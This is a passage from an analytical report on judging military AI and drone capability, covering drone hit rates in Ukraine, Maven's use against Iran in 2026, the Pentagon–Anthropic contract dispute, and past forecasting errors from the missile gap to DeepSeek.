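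Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect. In Ruzic's example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one costs $30,000. The measure is good, but the example assumes that the munition never misses. At the Russian hit rate, each success costs about $39,000, and at a 50% rate $60,000, not counting the reconnaissance drone. A Reaper that survived to destroy 1,000 targets would cost $30,000 per target, plus its missiles. The result therefore depends mostly on how long the Reaper survives, which varies with the enemy's air defences.

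Ruzic argues more broadly that sanctions pushed Russia towards cheap weapons and quick changes, and that this proved more lethal than the slower Western approach. Ruzic supports the claim about speed fairly well, citing upgrades that took weeks, compared with five to ten years for a typical Western programme. Supporting the claim about lethality would require a comparison with a similar Western munition used against similar targets under the same jamming. The closest the article comes is the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone funded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Ukraine had used it on more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how often it hit its targets. A Russian intelligence report that praised the components of captured Bumblebees is more telling, because Russian analysts had no product to promote.

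### How quickly the other side adapts

Combat results go out of date because the enemy studies them too. For example, Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported in June 2026 that Ukraine's FP-1 long-range strike drone might be recovering from "a long and steep decline" in effectiveness, though the signs of recovery come from the manufacturer. An assessor who had used a success rate from before the decline would have badly overestimated the drone's effectiveness, even though the drone itself had not got worse.

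Air defence over Ukraine has gone through a similar cycle. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russian jet-powered drones, and that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who needs foreign help with air defence, gave the spending figure, citing internal Russian documents. Other evidence points to a shift towards jets. In one attack on August 28, Russia launched 96 strike drones, 70% of them jet-powered, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026).

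A change in the mix of attacking drones can lower a defender's overall interception rate even if no weapon performs worse. Suppose the defenders stop 90% of propeller drones and 55% of jet drones. If jets make up 10% of the attack, 13.5% of all the drones get through. If jets make up 70%, 34.5% get through. An analyst who saw only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that the defenders' software had failed.

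Analysts should therefore date each hit rate, and preferably measure it repeatedly over time. A country whose drone hit rate falls from 75% to 40% and returns to 70% within two months may be in a better position than one whose rate stays at 60% because the enemy hasn't yet tried to counter its drones.

### The war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, is the largest known use of AI in American targeting. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). His office runs both systems and was explaining to lawmakers why it needed large investments.

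American forces used Maven heavily, but how much difference it made is not well established. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Planners can prepare a target list for the first day months ahead, and the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. After three weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2026), the campaign had settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day. The software had presumably not become slower, so something else was limiting the pace, perhaps the supply of weapons or of targets worth hitting.

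The claims about speed cover different steps. CSET reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools could turn processes that took hours or sometimes days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions. Stanley's statement describes targeting timelines shrinking from "days into seconds" and the time to synchronise targeting across the region falling "from weeks to hours". Cutting a day to a second is a speedup of 86,400 times, and cutting a week to an hour is a speedup of 168 times. Both claims can be true if the first describes one task and the second the whole process, but the second is more useful to an assessor.

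None of these figures covers accuracy. The targets on the first day included a school in a building that had once belonged to a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor. Iran said the attack killed 168 children. The reports don't establish whether Maven was involved in choosing the building. If the cause was an outdated record, faster software would only have led to the same mistake sooner. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

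The Pentagon could find out more without giving up Maven during a war. Stanley said in May that the Pentagon was still delivering small local data centres, linked to Maven, to forward units. It could compare units that received theirs in April with similar units still waiting, by the share of strikes that hit the intended target and the number that hit something else.

#### Cheap drones against American forces

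There is less public evidence about Iran's cheap drones. Stanley called firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone "a losing equation", and said that Iranian drones and missiles had attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stanley's statement doesn't give the number of drones Iran launched, the number that got through or the damage they did.

The equation also leaves out the value of what the missile protects. If a drone has a 1% chance of destroying a $500 million radar, the expected loss is $5 million, so a $3 million interceptor is worth firing. The defender's problem is running out of interceptors, as in Hughes's salvo equations. Drones in this price range have usually flown to coordinates entered before launch, so their use against American forces is good evidence for the value of large numbers of cheap drones but weak evidence for the value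 of AI.

### When the best model is off limits

An index of national AI strength counts every model that US companies build, but the US military can use only those that are permitted by contracts and courts and available on classified networks. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that these two sets of models can differ greatly.

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and its model Claude supplied Maven's language functions. According to press reports that CSIS cites, it also did so during the war with Iran. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon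 work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

*US AI arms race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article based on New York Times reporting, reports that a mid-July letter required major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from Air Force weapons and control systems by September 1. About a month later, the contractors learned that they didn't have to do so immediately. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, on American military networks and for possible use against foreign ones.

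Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designation in court, and CSIS described the early results as mixed. In August, the Pentagon could still reverse the contractors' reprieve, depending on how the litigation ended, according to *US AI arms race*.

How much such a ban harms military capability depends on the available substitutes. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to provide models for classified networks, so American forces need not fall back on a much weaker one. The delay in switching models probably does more harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that fitting a new model into classified systems took a lot of work. A rival could gain from that delay even if its own models were worse.

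The case also shows that a formal ban is poor evidence of what a force is using. An analyst who relied on the July letter would have stopped counting Claude among American capabilities too early. Reports from the spring may also be out of date, because contractors may have since replaced Claude in some places.

### Counting users

In official figures on the American military's use of AI, Stanley reported over 50,000 users of Maven and more than 1.2 million of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The department hopes to reach over three million people, of whom about 40% use GenAI.mil and fewer than 2% use Maven.

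Maven's user count has probably grown more slowly than some estimates suggest. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 users in May 2026 by taking a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Stanley's figure from May 2026 implies a doubling time closer to nine months, which is still fast. The difference is a reason to prefer a user count to a company's growth rate.

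A "user" may be someone who logs in every hour or someone who tried the system once. About 30,000 people have had training on GenAI.mil, or one for every 40 users. Users have deployed over 60,000 AI agents on it, but that total doesn't show how many are still in use. Searching a legal code with a chatbot is also very different from using AI to direct artillery.

In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (August 2025), Radha Plumb and Michael Horowitz applied the idea of adoption capacity to the Pentagon. They argued that, as often happens in large organisations, its impressive pilot projects fail to scale. They thought that adoption would decide the military AI race between the United States and China. They objected to the Pentagon's moving its AI office into the research department because they feared this would make AI look like an experiment. Plumb had previously run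 that office, so the objection was partly a defence of its standing.

*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) had already predicted that many projects would never work and that others would fail to scale or be "fielded yet rarely used". Maven's spread and GenAI.mil's million users are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this prediction, but they do not show that AI has changed how the typical brigade works.

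Plumb and Horowitz give a counterexample, the programme to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. It produced a basic working version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later. But CSIS notes that GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide this effort and wasn't tracking progress towards concrete goals. The two accounts are compatible, because a military can install software at every headquarters before deciding what it should improve.

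Mundane problems may be holding back wider use. CSET examined how similar tools could help resupply ammunition and plan air operations, and found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. American planners still work to a 72-hour cycle for daily air missions. If AI cut a six-hour step to a few seconds, the cycle would still take about 66 hours. Tracking the length of the cycle each year would show more about adoption than another count of user accounts.

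### From one war to another

Most assessors want to use these results to judge a different situation, such as a war over Taiwan. A hit rate depends on the conditions in which it was measured, so it helps to ask which of those conditions would still hold in the new situation.

| Evidence | Conditions behind it | What could differ around Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maven in the war with Iran | Working networks; aircraft able to keep striking; mostly targets on land | Attacks on satellites and data links; stronger air defences; ships that keep moving |
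| AI guidance on Ukrainian drones | Short flights; heavy jamming; vehicles and positions on land | Long flights over water with few landmarks; larger, better-defended targets |
| Russian Lancet strikes | Reconnaissance drones overhead to find the target | Fewer places from which such drones could watch safely |

Maven's early training images came mainly from deserts, so they suited Iran better than they would the western Pacific. Its dependence on many data feeds would matter more against China, which has prepared to attack them. The Pentagon plans portable data centres that could keep working without a connection, but the plan doesn't show how well they would work under attack.

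The ability to adapt may not transfer either. Ruzic calls Ukraine's military AI system the fastest-adapting in the world, but thinks other countries can't copy it in peacetime. Donors pay for equipment within days, engineers work beside the units and send them updates under fire, and the public accepts risks because the country's survival is at stake. Other militaries could place engineers with combat units or tie contracts to results in the field, as the 18th Airborne Corps partly did. A war over Taiwan might also be too short for many rounds of adaptation, in which case the software each side had on the first day would matter more than it has in Ukraine.

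Failures in one war are usually a better guide to other wars than successes are. If cheap Iranian drones and missiles could threaten data centres in the Gulf, a country with far more missiles could probably do the same to similar sites within its range. Maven's record against Iran, however, is only weak evidence that it would perform as well against China. China's army has not yet used its own AI in a major war, so there is no Chinese combat record to compare with the American one.

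## Past estimates checked against events

No war has yet tested a forecast about American and Chinese military AI. But analysts have estimated rivals' strength since the start of the Cold War, and later events have shown how accurate many of those estimates were. Well-known mistakes dominate this record because governments and scholars investigate surprises far more often than forecasts that came true. The cases below include several estimates that proved about right, but they still can't show how often such forecasts fail.

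### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. U.S. intelligence agencies disagreed about its size, and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memo for a senior CIA official, lists the forecasts they had made the year before.

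By mid-1961, US intelligence agencies had lowered their joint estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 50 and 100, which a memo in the State Department's published records calls "probably too high". In September they cut it to between 10 and 25, in an estimate that the State Department reproduces in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1963 |
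| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, dissenting in September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later evidence | About 4 | 105–120 |

The main change in 1961 was that new reconnaissance satellites gave analysts their first positive identification of Soviet ICBM bases. Before that, they had mostly reasoned from what Soviet industry could build and what Soviet planners ought to want. In June, the CIA (1961) had acknowledged that it had good information on production and units for estimating bombers, but had to rely much more on indirect evidence for missiles.

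The reasoning failed because the Soviet Union didn't build as many missiles as it could have. Its first ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The September estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for a better design, while using propaganda to suggest they had a large force. A small group of American analysts had reported in April 1960 that the only operational ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, but the official forecasts stayed high for another year.

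The same estimate also contained two successes. It put the number of launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States, at 250 to 300. This was almost exactly what the agencies had said before they had the new evidence. Its forecast of 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963 also held up. The forecasters had started from construction sites. At most, they thought, 12 sites with eight launchers each would be under way by the end of 1961, and all could be ready in time:

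(12 × 8) + 25 already working = 121

According to a later estimate in the State Department's records, between 105 and 120 launchers were operational in October 1963. By then, analysts had found 18 sites with about 220 launchers, only about half of which were finished. Work on all 18 sites had begun before December 1961. The forecasters had assumed too few sites and too fast a pace of construction, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

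In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's published forecasts from the 1960s with the number of missiles the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had nearly always been too low. Analysts may have overcorrected for the missile gap, when American forecasts had been too high, or they may have assumed that the Soviet Union would stop adding missiles once it had about as many as the United States.

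### What the Soviet Union spent on defence

Soviet military spending was harder to observe than Soviet missiles. The Soviet government published a defence budget of about 17 billion rubles a year in the 1970s, which US officials did not believe. The CIA therefore listed everything it thought the Soviet armed forces had bought or used, multiplied each quantity by an estimated price, and added up the results. Using this method, the CIA estimated until the mid-1970s that defence took about 6 to 8% of Soviet output.

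Marshall thought the share was more likely 10 to 20%. In a letter from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) to a congressional staff member, he argued that Soviet prices hid much of the cost. The best scientists and materials went to military work, but wages and prices only partly reflected their quality. Civilian ministries and organisations helped pay for pre-conscription military training, which occupied 75,000 to 100,000 instructors. Soviet arms factories also appeared less efficient than the CIA had assumed.

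In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate to between 11 and 13%. Noren, who had worked on these estimates, reports in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that the figure for 1975 rose from 34 billion rubles to between 55 and 60 billion. Marshall's range contained the new figure, but his letter shows that the CIA had already lost confidence in the old one. Critics attributed the change to a secret Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970 that had reached the West, while the CIA said its own work on prices would have led to the revision anyway.

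About 90% of the increase in the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending came from a better understanding of prices and costs. Of the roughly 24 billion rubles added for 1975, only about 2 billion represented larger forces or programmes. The increase is easily misread as a discovery of more Soviet weapons, but the CIA's view of how strong Soviet forces were hardly changed. If anything, the revision was bad news for the Soviet Union, because the same tanks and missiles were costing it much more than the CIA had thought.

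The CIA then made an error in the opposite direction. It assumed that Soviet defence spending would keep growing by 4 to 5% a year, and as late as April 1981 a study based on more than 40 research projects supported this. In 1983 the agency announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. Noren writes that senior people in the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted the finding because it came as President Reagan's military build-up was gathering speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported in 1986 that American intelligence had moved the start of the slowdown back to 1974. If total spending grew by 2% a year, an analyst who assumed 4.5% would overstate it by about 16% after six years.

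Nobody has settled how large the Soviet defence burden was. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003) compares estimates for 1980. The CIA's is 15.2% of output, while the Soviet budget as officials restated it in 1989 implies 7.9%. If the restated budget were complete, the CIA's original figure would have been more accurate than its replacement, and Marshall would have been wrong. But some observers suspected soon after its release that it was incomplete. The paper also presents a Soviet document of uncertain authenticity, which a colleague of Harrison's had received unsolicited. It implies a higher burden than any of the earlier estimates.

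The CIA also underestimated Soviet oil production. In 1977 it predicted that output would peak by the early 1980s at no more than 600 million tons a year and then fall sharply. Instead, output reached 616 million tons in 1983 and 624 million in 1987. The analysts had correctly identified the problems in the oilfields but underestimated the Soviet government's willingness to move money to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. The CIA's long-range growth forecast of 1954 was more accurate. It projected 4.2 or 5.2% a year up to 1975, and the agency later estimated actual growth at 5.1%.

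### Casualties in the 1991 Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, analysts spent five months forecasting how many Americans would die driving Iraqi forces out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects most of their figures and methods.

| Forecast | Method | Americans killed | Killed and wounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official figures in the press, September | Reportedly computer models | Not given | 20,000–30,000 |
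| Barry Posen, November | Loss rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 1,000 in the better case | 4,000–10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, December | His adaptive dynamic model | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy, January | A combat model based on past battles | About 1,150 | About 5,800 |
| John Mearsheimer, January | Comparison of the two armies' quality | Fewer than 1,000 | Not given |
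| Outcome | | About 150 | About 600 |

The official figures were at least 30 times too high. Mearsheimer came closest, without using a model. He told Chicago Tribune readers that American forces would "clobber" the Iraqis and reach Kuwait City within a day or two of starting the ground war, according to The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991). The ground war lasted about four days.

These forecasts do not clearly show that judgement beat calculation. Mearsheimer gave an upper limit, which is easier to get right than a specific number, and his limit was about the same as Posen's better case. He also expected the decisive battles to take place in the heart of the Iraqi defences, but the main American force went around them, and he did not foresee more than five weeks of bombing before the ground attack. Among the calculated forecasts, those from models tied to past battles did better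 than the Pentagon's. In *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Anderson, an Army officer, argues that Dupuy's historical method would have served the Army's planners better than the doctrine they relied on.

Posen, Epstein and Dupuy used different methods, and the lower end or main case of each forecast was between 1,000 and 1,150 deaths. All three overestimated deaths by a factor of about seven because they assumed that the Iraqi army would stand and fight. This shared assumption made their agreement weaker evidence than it might have seemed in January 1991. Epstein defended his model by telling the Los Angeles Times (1991) that "the Iraqis didn't resist." In *The Perfect Enemy*, John Mueller criticises accounts of the war for paying almost no attention to Iraqi morale, while Biddle attributed the low losses to new technology used against poorly skilled troops.

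Some of the official figures were closer to planning figures than forecasts. Medical staff planned for 20,000 casualties, and the command that supplied replacement soldiers planned for the same number in the first five days. They had good reason to aim high, because a hospital that prepares for 20,000 casualties and receives 600 wastes some beds, while one that prepares for too few loses patients. Treating these figures as the most likely outcome was a mistake.

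The early forecasts may also have been wrong partly because they influenced the war plan. They probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps. The Bush administration approved a larger force and an attack around the flank, partly because the expected losses were so high. Dupuy had considered a plan closer to the one used, with bombing and a siege before a ground attack, but the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) notes that he published no casualty figure for it.

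### Kyiv in three days

When Russia massed troops around Ukraine in late 2021, American intelligence agencies correctly warned of an invasion, but their forecast of what would follow was much less accurate. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces never took the city and withdrew from the area after about five weeks.

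In the CSIS report *The Russia-Ukraine War*, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) reviewed 181 published analyses, mostly from think tanks and major news outlets. They found that 10 to 20 experts dominated the discussion and largely agreed with one another. Some predicted that Russia could devastate Ukraine's eastern forces within 40 minutes. The major think tanks had published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's perspective, and almost all the experts specialised in Russia.

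Many analysts began with the totals in *The Military Balance*, the yearbook that RAND had used for its scorecard. Russia had about 900,000 active troops and Ukraine 209,000, a ratio of more than four to one. But Russia had put only about 175,000 troops on the border, slightly fewer than Ukraine's active force even before Ukraine called up reservists. The front was about 1,000 kilometres long, so Russia had about 175 soldiers per kilometre, including support troops.

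Analysts also overrated the quality of the Russian army. Since 2008, Russia had spent heavily on aircraft, missiles and professional soldiers, staged large exercises, and fought in Syria. But the exercises were scripted, and Russian pilots in Syria had faced little serious air defence. Analysts rarely mentioned Russian corruption, although they often cited corruption as a Ukrainian weakness. Few studied supply. One who did, the American officer Alex Vershinin, calculated in November 2021 that the Russian army had too few trucks to sustain a major offensive far from its railways without pausing. Shortages of fuel and food soon held up the columns outside Kyiv.

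The improvement in Ukraine's army got much less attention. After a bloody defeat at Ilovaisk in 2014, Ukraine doubled its number of artillery battalions, built up a corps of sergeants, and adopted software that cut its guns' deployment time by 80%. British officers who trained Ukrainian troops had seen some of this progress. But according to the historian Hew Strachan's foreword to the CSIS report, reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Britain filed the trainers' reports under defence engagement, and they never reached the people assessing a possible war. This is another example of Bracken's problem of separated information, though here the neglected side was a partner.

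The experts have a partial defence. CNAS (2022) summarised a discussion in which several of them pointed out that combat performance is hard to predict and that the Russian plan went against Russia's own doctrine and past practice and lacked even a single overall commander. An analyst who had studied Russian manuals closely would have expected a more competent attack. The scholar Bettina Renz also judges the forecasters more leniently because war is so uncertain. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) adds that analysts naturally count concrete things, and that the American capture of Baghdad in 2003 was a tempting comparison.

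These replies explain why the forecasts were wrong better than they explain why the forecasters were so confident. Suppose one analyst had given Kyiv a 95% chance of falling and another had given it 60%. Both expected the city to fall, but the second gave the actual outcome a 40% chance and the first only 5%, so the first forecast was worse by a factor of eight. If war is as unpredictable as Renz argues, the forecasts should have been closer to 60% than to 95%.

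Strachan concedes that some of the pre-war pessimism later looked more accurate. Many Western officials expected too much of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which failed to break through deep Russian defences. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the Russian army had adapted considerably but still could not turn its advantages in troops and ammunition into a major breakthrough. An analyst who simply switched from rating Russia as strong to rating it as weak in 2022 would have been wrong again within 18 months.

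### Japan's Fifth Generation

Forecasts about AI have a shorter record. The first large scare was about Japan, which in 1982 began a ten-year government project to build "fifth generation" computers. These were meant to reason with facts and rules, use many processors at once, and converse with people in ordinary language. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing and urged an American response.

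The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, pilots an electronic assistant, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. The Japanese project gave DARPA an argument for funding, though the agency had its own reasons for wanting the work.

Japan spent about $400 million and built working machines, but hardly anyone bought or copied them. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that the specialized hardware offered little advantage, and rule-based programs were too brittle for most real problems. In 1992 the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone. The forecasters had treated an official plan as a guide to future strength. The plan committed Japan to one technical approach for ten years in a field that changed much faster.

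Strategic Computing missed most of its own goals too. Its vehicle could follow roads slowly but wasn't close to crossing a battlefield. In 2005, about 20 years after DARPA's first trials, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in another of the agency's programmes. DARPA's AI research did have one celebrated success in the Strategic Computing years, a program called DART that helped plan the movement of troops and supplies during the Gulf crisis. The agency later said that DART had repaid 30 years of its spending on AI. DARPA was judging its own spending, but the useful product it chose as its example was a scheduling tool rather than the robot vehicle that had impressed people in 1983.

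Enthusiasts in the 1980s correctly predicted that AI would need large numbers of processors working in parallel, but they misjudged both the timing and what the processors would run, which turned out to be neural networks.

### Half of America's level, or the Saudi Arabia of data

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, built one of the first indices to compare AI in China and the United States. It covered hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33, and China led only in data.

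Others thought data would decide the contest. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the important discoveries had already happened, so the advantage would go to whoever had the most data and the most driven entrepreneurs. Lee wrote that if data was the new oil, China was the new Saudi Arabia. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people were paying for meals, taxis and bicycles with their phones, which created a record of each payment.

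Those records were little help in building the systems that mattered most after 2020. Developers trained large language models mainly on text, much of it in English and available to companies in either country. More discoveries followed, and chips became the scarcest input. Ding's index was a better guide to the next few years than Lee's argument because it treated data as one factor among several and identified chips as a Chinese weakness.

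The score itself is harder to check, because no event could prove that a country had "half" of another's AI capability. China's score was 52% of the American one in Ding's index and is 47% in Stanford's latest. The two indices use different indicators and scales, so the similar percentages don't show that China stood still.

Lee's argument was also more accurate in fields where China did have unusual data. Chinese companies were among the leaders in American government tests of face recognition in 2018. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman later found that Chinese firms whose police contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to produce more commercial software. A similar advantage could still appear in robotics if Chinese factories collect far more recordings of robots at work than anyone else.

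### "Already over" in 2021

Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in September 2021. The next month he told the Financial Times that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years, and that the contest was "already over" in his opinion. He blamed slow Pentagon bureaucracy, Google's reluctance to work with the military, and long debates about AI ethics.

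Chaillan based his judgement on three years of trying to modernise Pentagon software, without an index or model. This gave him good evidence about American failures, but he was comparing them with a Chinese effort he could see only from outside. At about the same time, many PLA officers and engineers, who knew their own side's problems best, thought China was behind.

Chaillan's 2021 claim that the competition was "already over" is plainly wrong five years later. American companies have the leading models, and the Pentagon has used AI in a large air campaign. His longer forecast cannot be judged yet, because its 15 to 20 years end between 2036 and 2041. His diagnosis that the Pentagon struggles to adopt AI has held up better, since adoption is still widely seen as its main difficulty.

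### Before and after DeepSeek

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the American lead over China in AI at two or three years. By December he said that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. Most people noticed several weeks later, after DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors questioned whether so many chips would still be needed.

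A figure of about $5.6 million for training the model drove much of the alarm. DeepSeek had published the calculation in December, for V3, the model on which it built R1:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

The cost figure in DeepSeek's paper covered only the final training run. The paper expressly excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also left out staff and the cost of buying the chips. Some commentators wrongly compared it with the total budgets of American companies, which cover the costs of a whole laboratory.

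In 1976, the CIA revised its estimates after learning that Soviet weapons cost more than Washington had thought. The DeepSeek episode was the reverse, because Washington learned that a good Chinese model cost less than it had thought. The weapons and the model were no better after analysts corrected their prices. But the lower price does affect what a developer can build next, since needing less compute for one model leaves more for others.

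Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a more measured estimate that month. He wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the existing trend of falling prices. He ran a competing company and was arguing for export controls, so readers had reason for caution, but his estimate has held up well. In late 2026, analysts who measure the gap in months still put it at up to nine. That is far less than the two or three years of early 2024, but more than the parity some people announced in January 2025.

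It is still unclear whether export controls will widen the gap as models need more compute, and whether American laboratories' unreleased models make the gap larger than it appears. R1 also provided almost no evidence of what the PLA could achieve with such a model.

### Sorting the errors

Most of these mistakes fall into five groups, and several cases belong in more than one.

| Error | Clear example | A check that could have caught it |
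| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting what is visible | Comparing all of Russia's troops with all of Ukraine's | Count only the forces that can take part in the scenario |
| Worst-case assumptions | Assuming that Moscow would build ICBMs as fast as it could | Publish the most likely figure next to the worst one |
| Treating purchases as skill | Judging Russian pilots by their new aircraft | Look for exercises in which the other side is free to win |
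| Ignoring the opponent's adaptation | Missing Ukraine's reforms after 2014, or Moscow's move into Siberian oil | Ask what the opponent would do if it had read the forecast |
| Institutional interest | Resisting evidence that Soviet arms purchases had levelled off | Get separate estimates from people who would gain and lose by the answer |

Self-interest is the hardest of these to prove. In 1960 the Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles built in response, had the highest forecast of Soviet ICBMs, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had the lowest. Each forecast matched the service's interests, but the Army and Navy were closest to the truth, so an interested party can still be right. Self-interest can also favour a low estimate of a threat. A company that sells chips to China, for example, benefits if people think the PLA has little use for them.

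Worst-case assumptions also compound when several estimates are multiplied. Suppose an assessor of Chinese drone swarms doubles the likely figures for production, the share of drones that get through jamming, and the share of those that hit, to be safe. Each assumption may be defensible, but together they make the estimated threat eight times the likely one.

Analysts can also learn the wrong lesson from a previous mistake. The Gulf War taught many of them to value quality over numbers, because a skilled, modern American force routed Iraq's large army in days with few losses. In 2022 they expected Russia to do the same to Ukraine, but they were judging the quality of Russia's force by the precision missiles, new aircraft and electronic warfare equipment it had bought.
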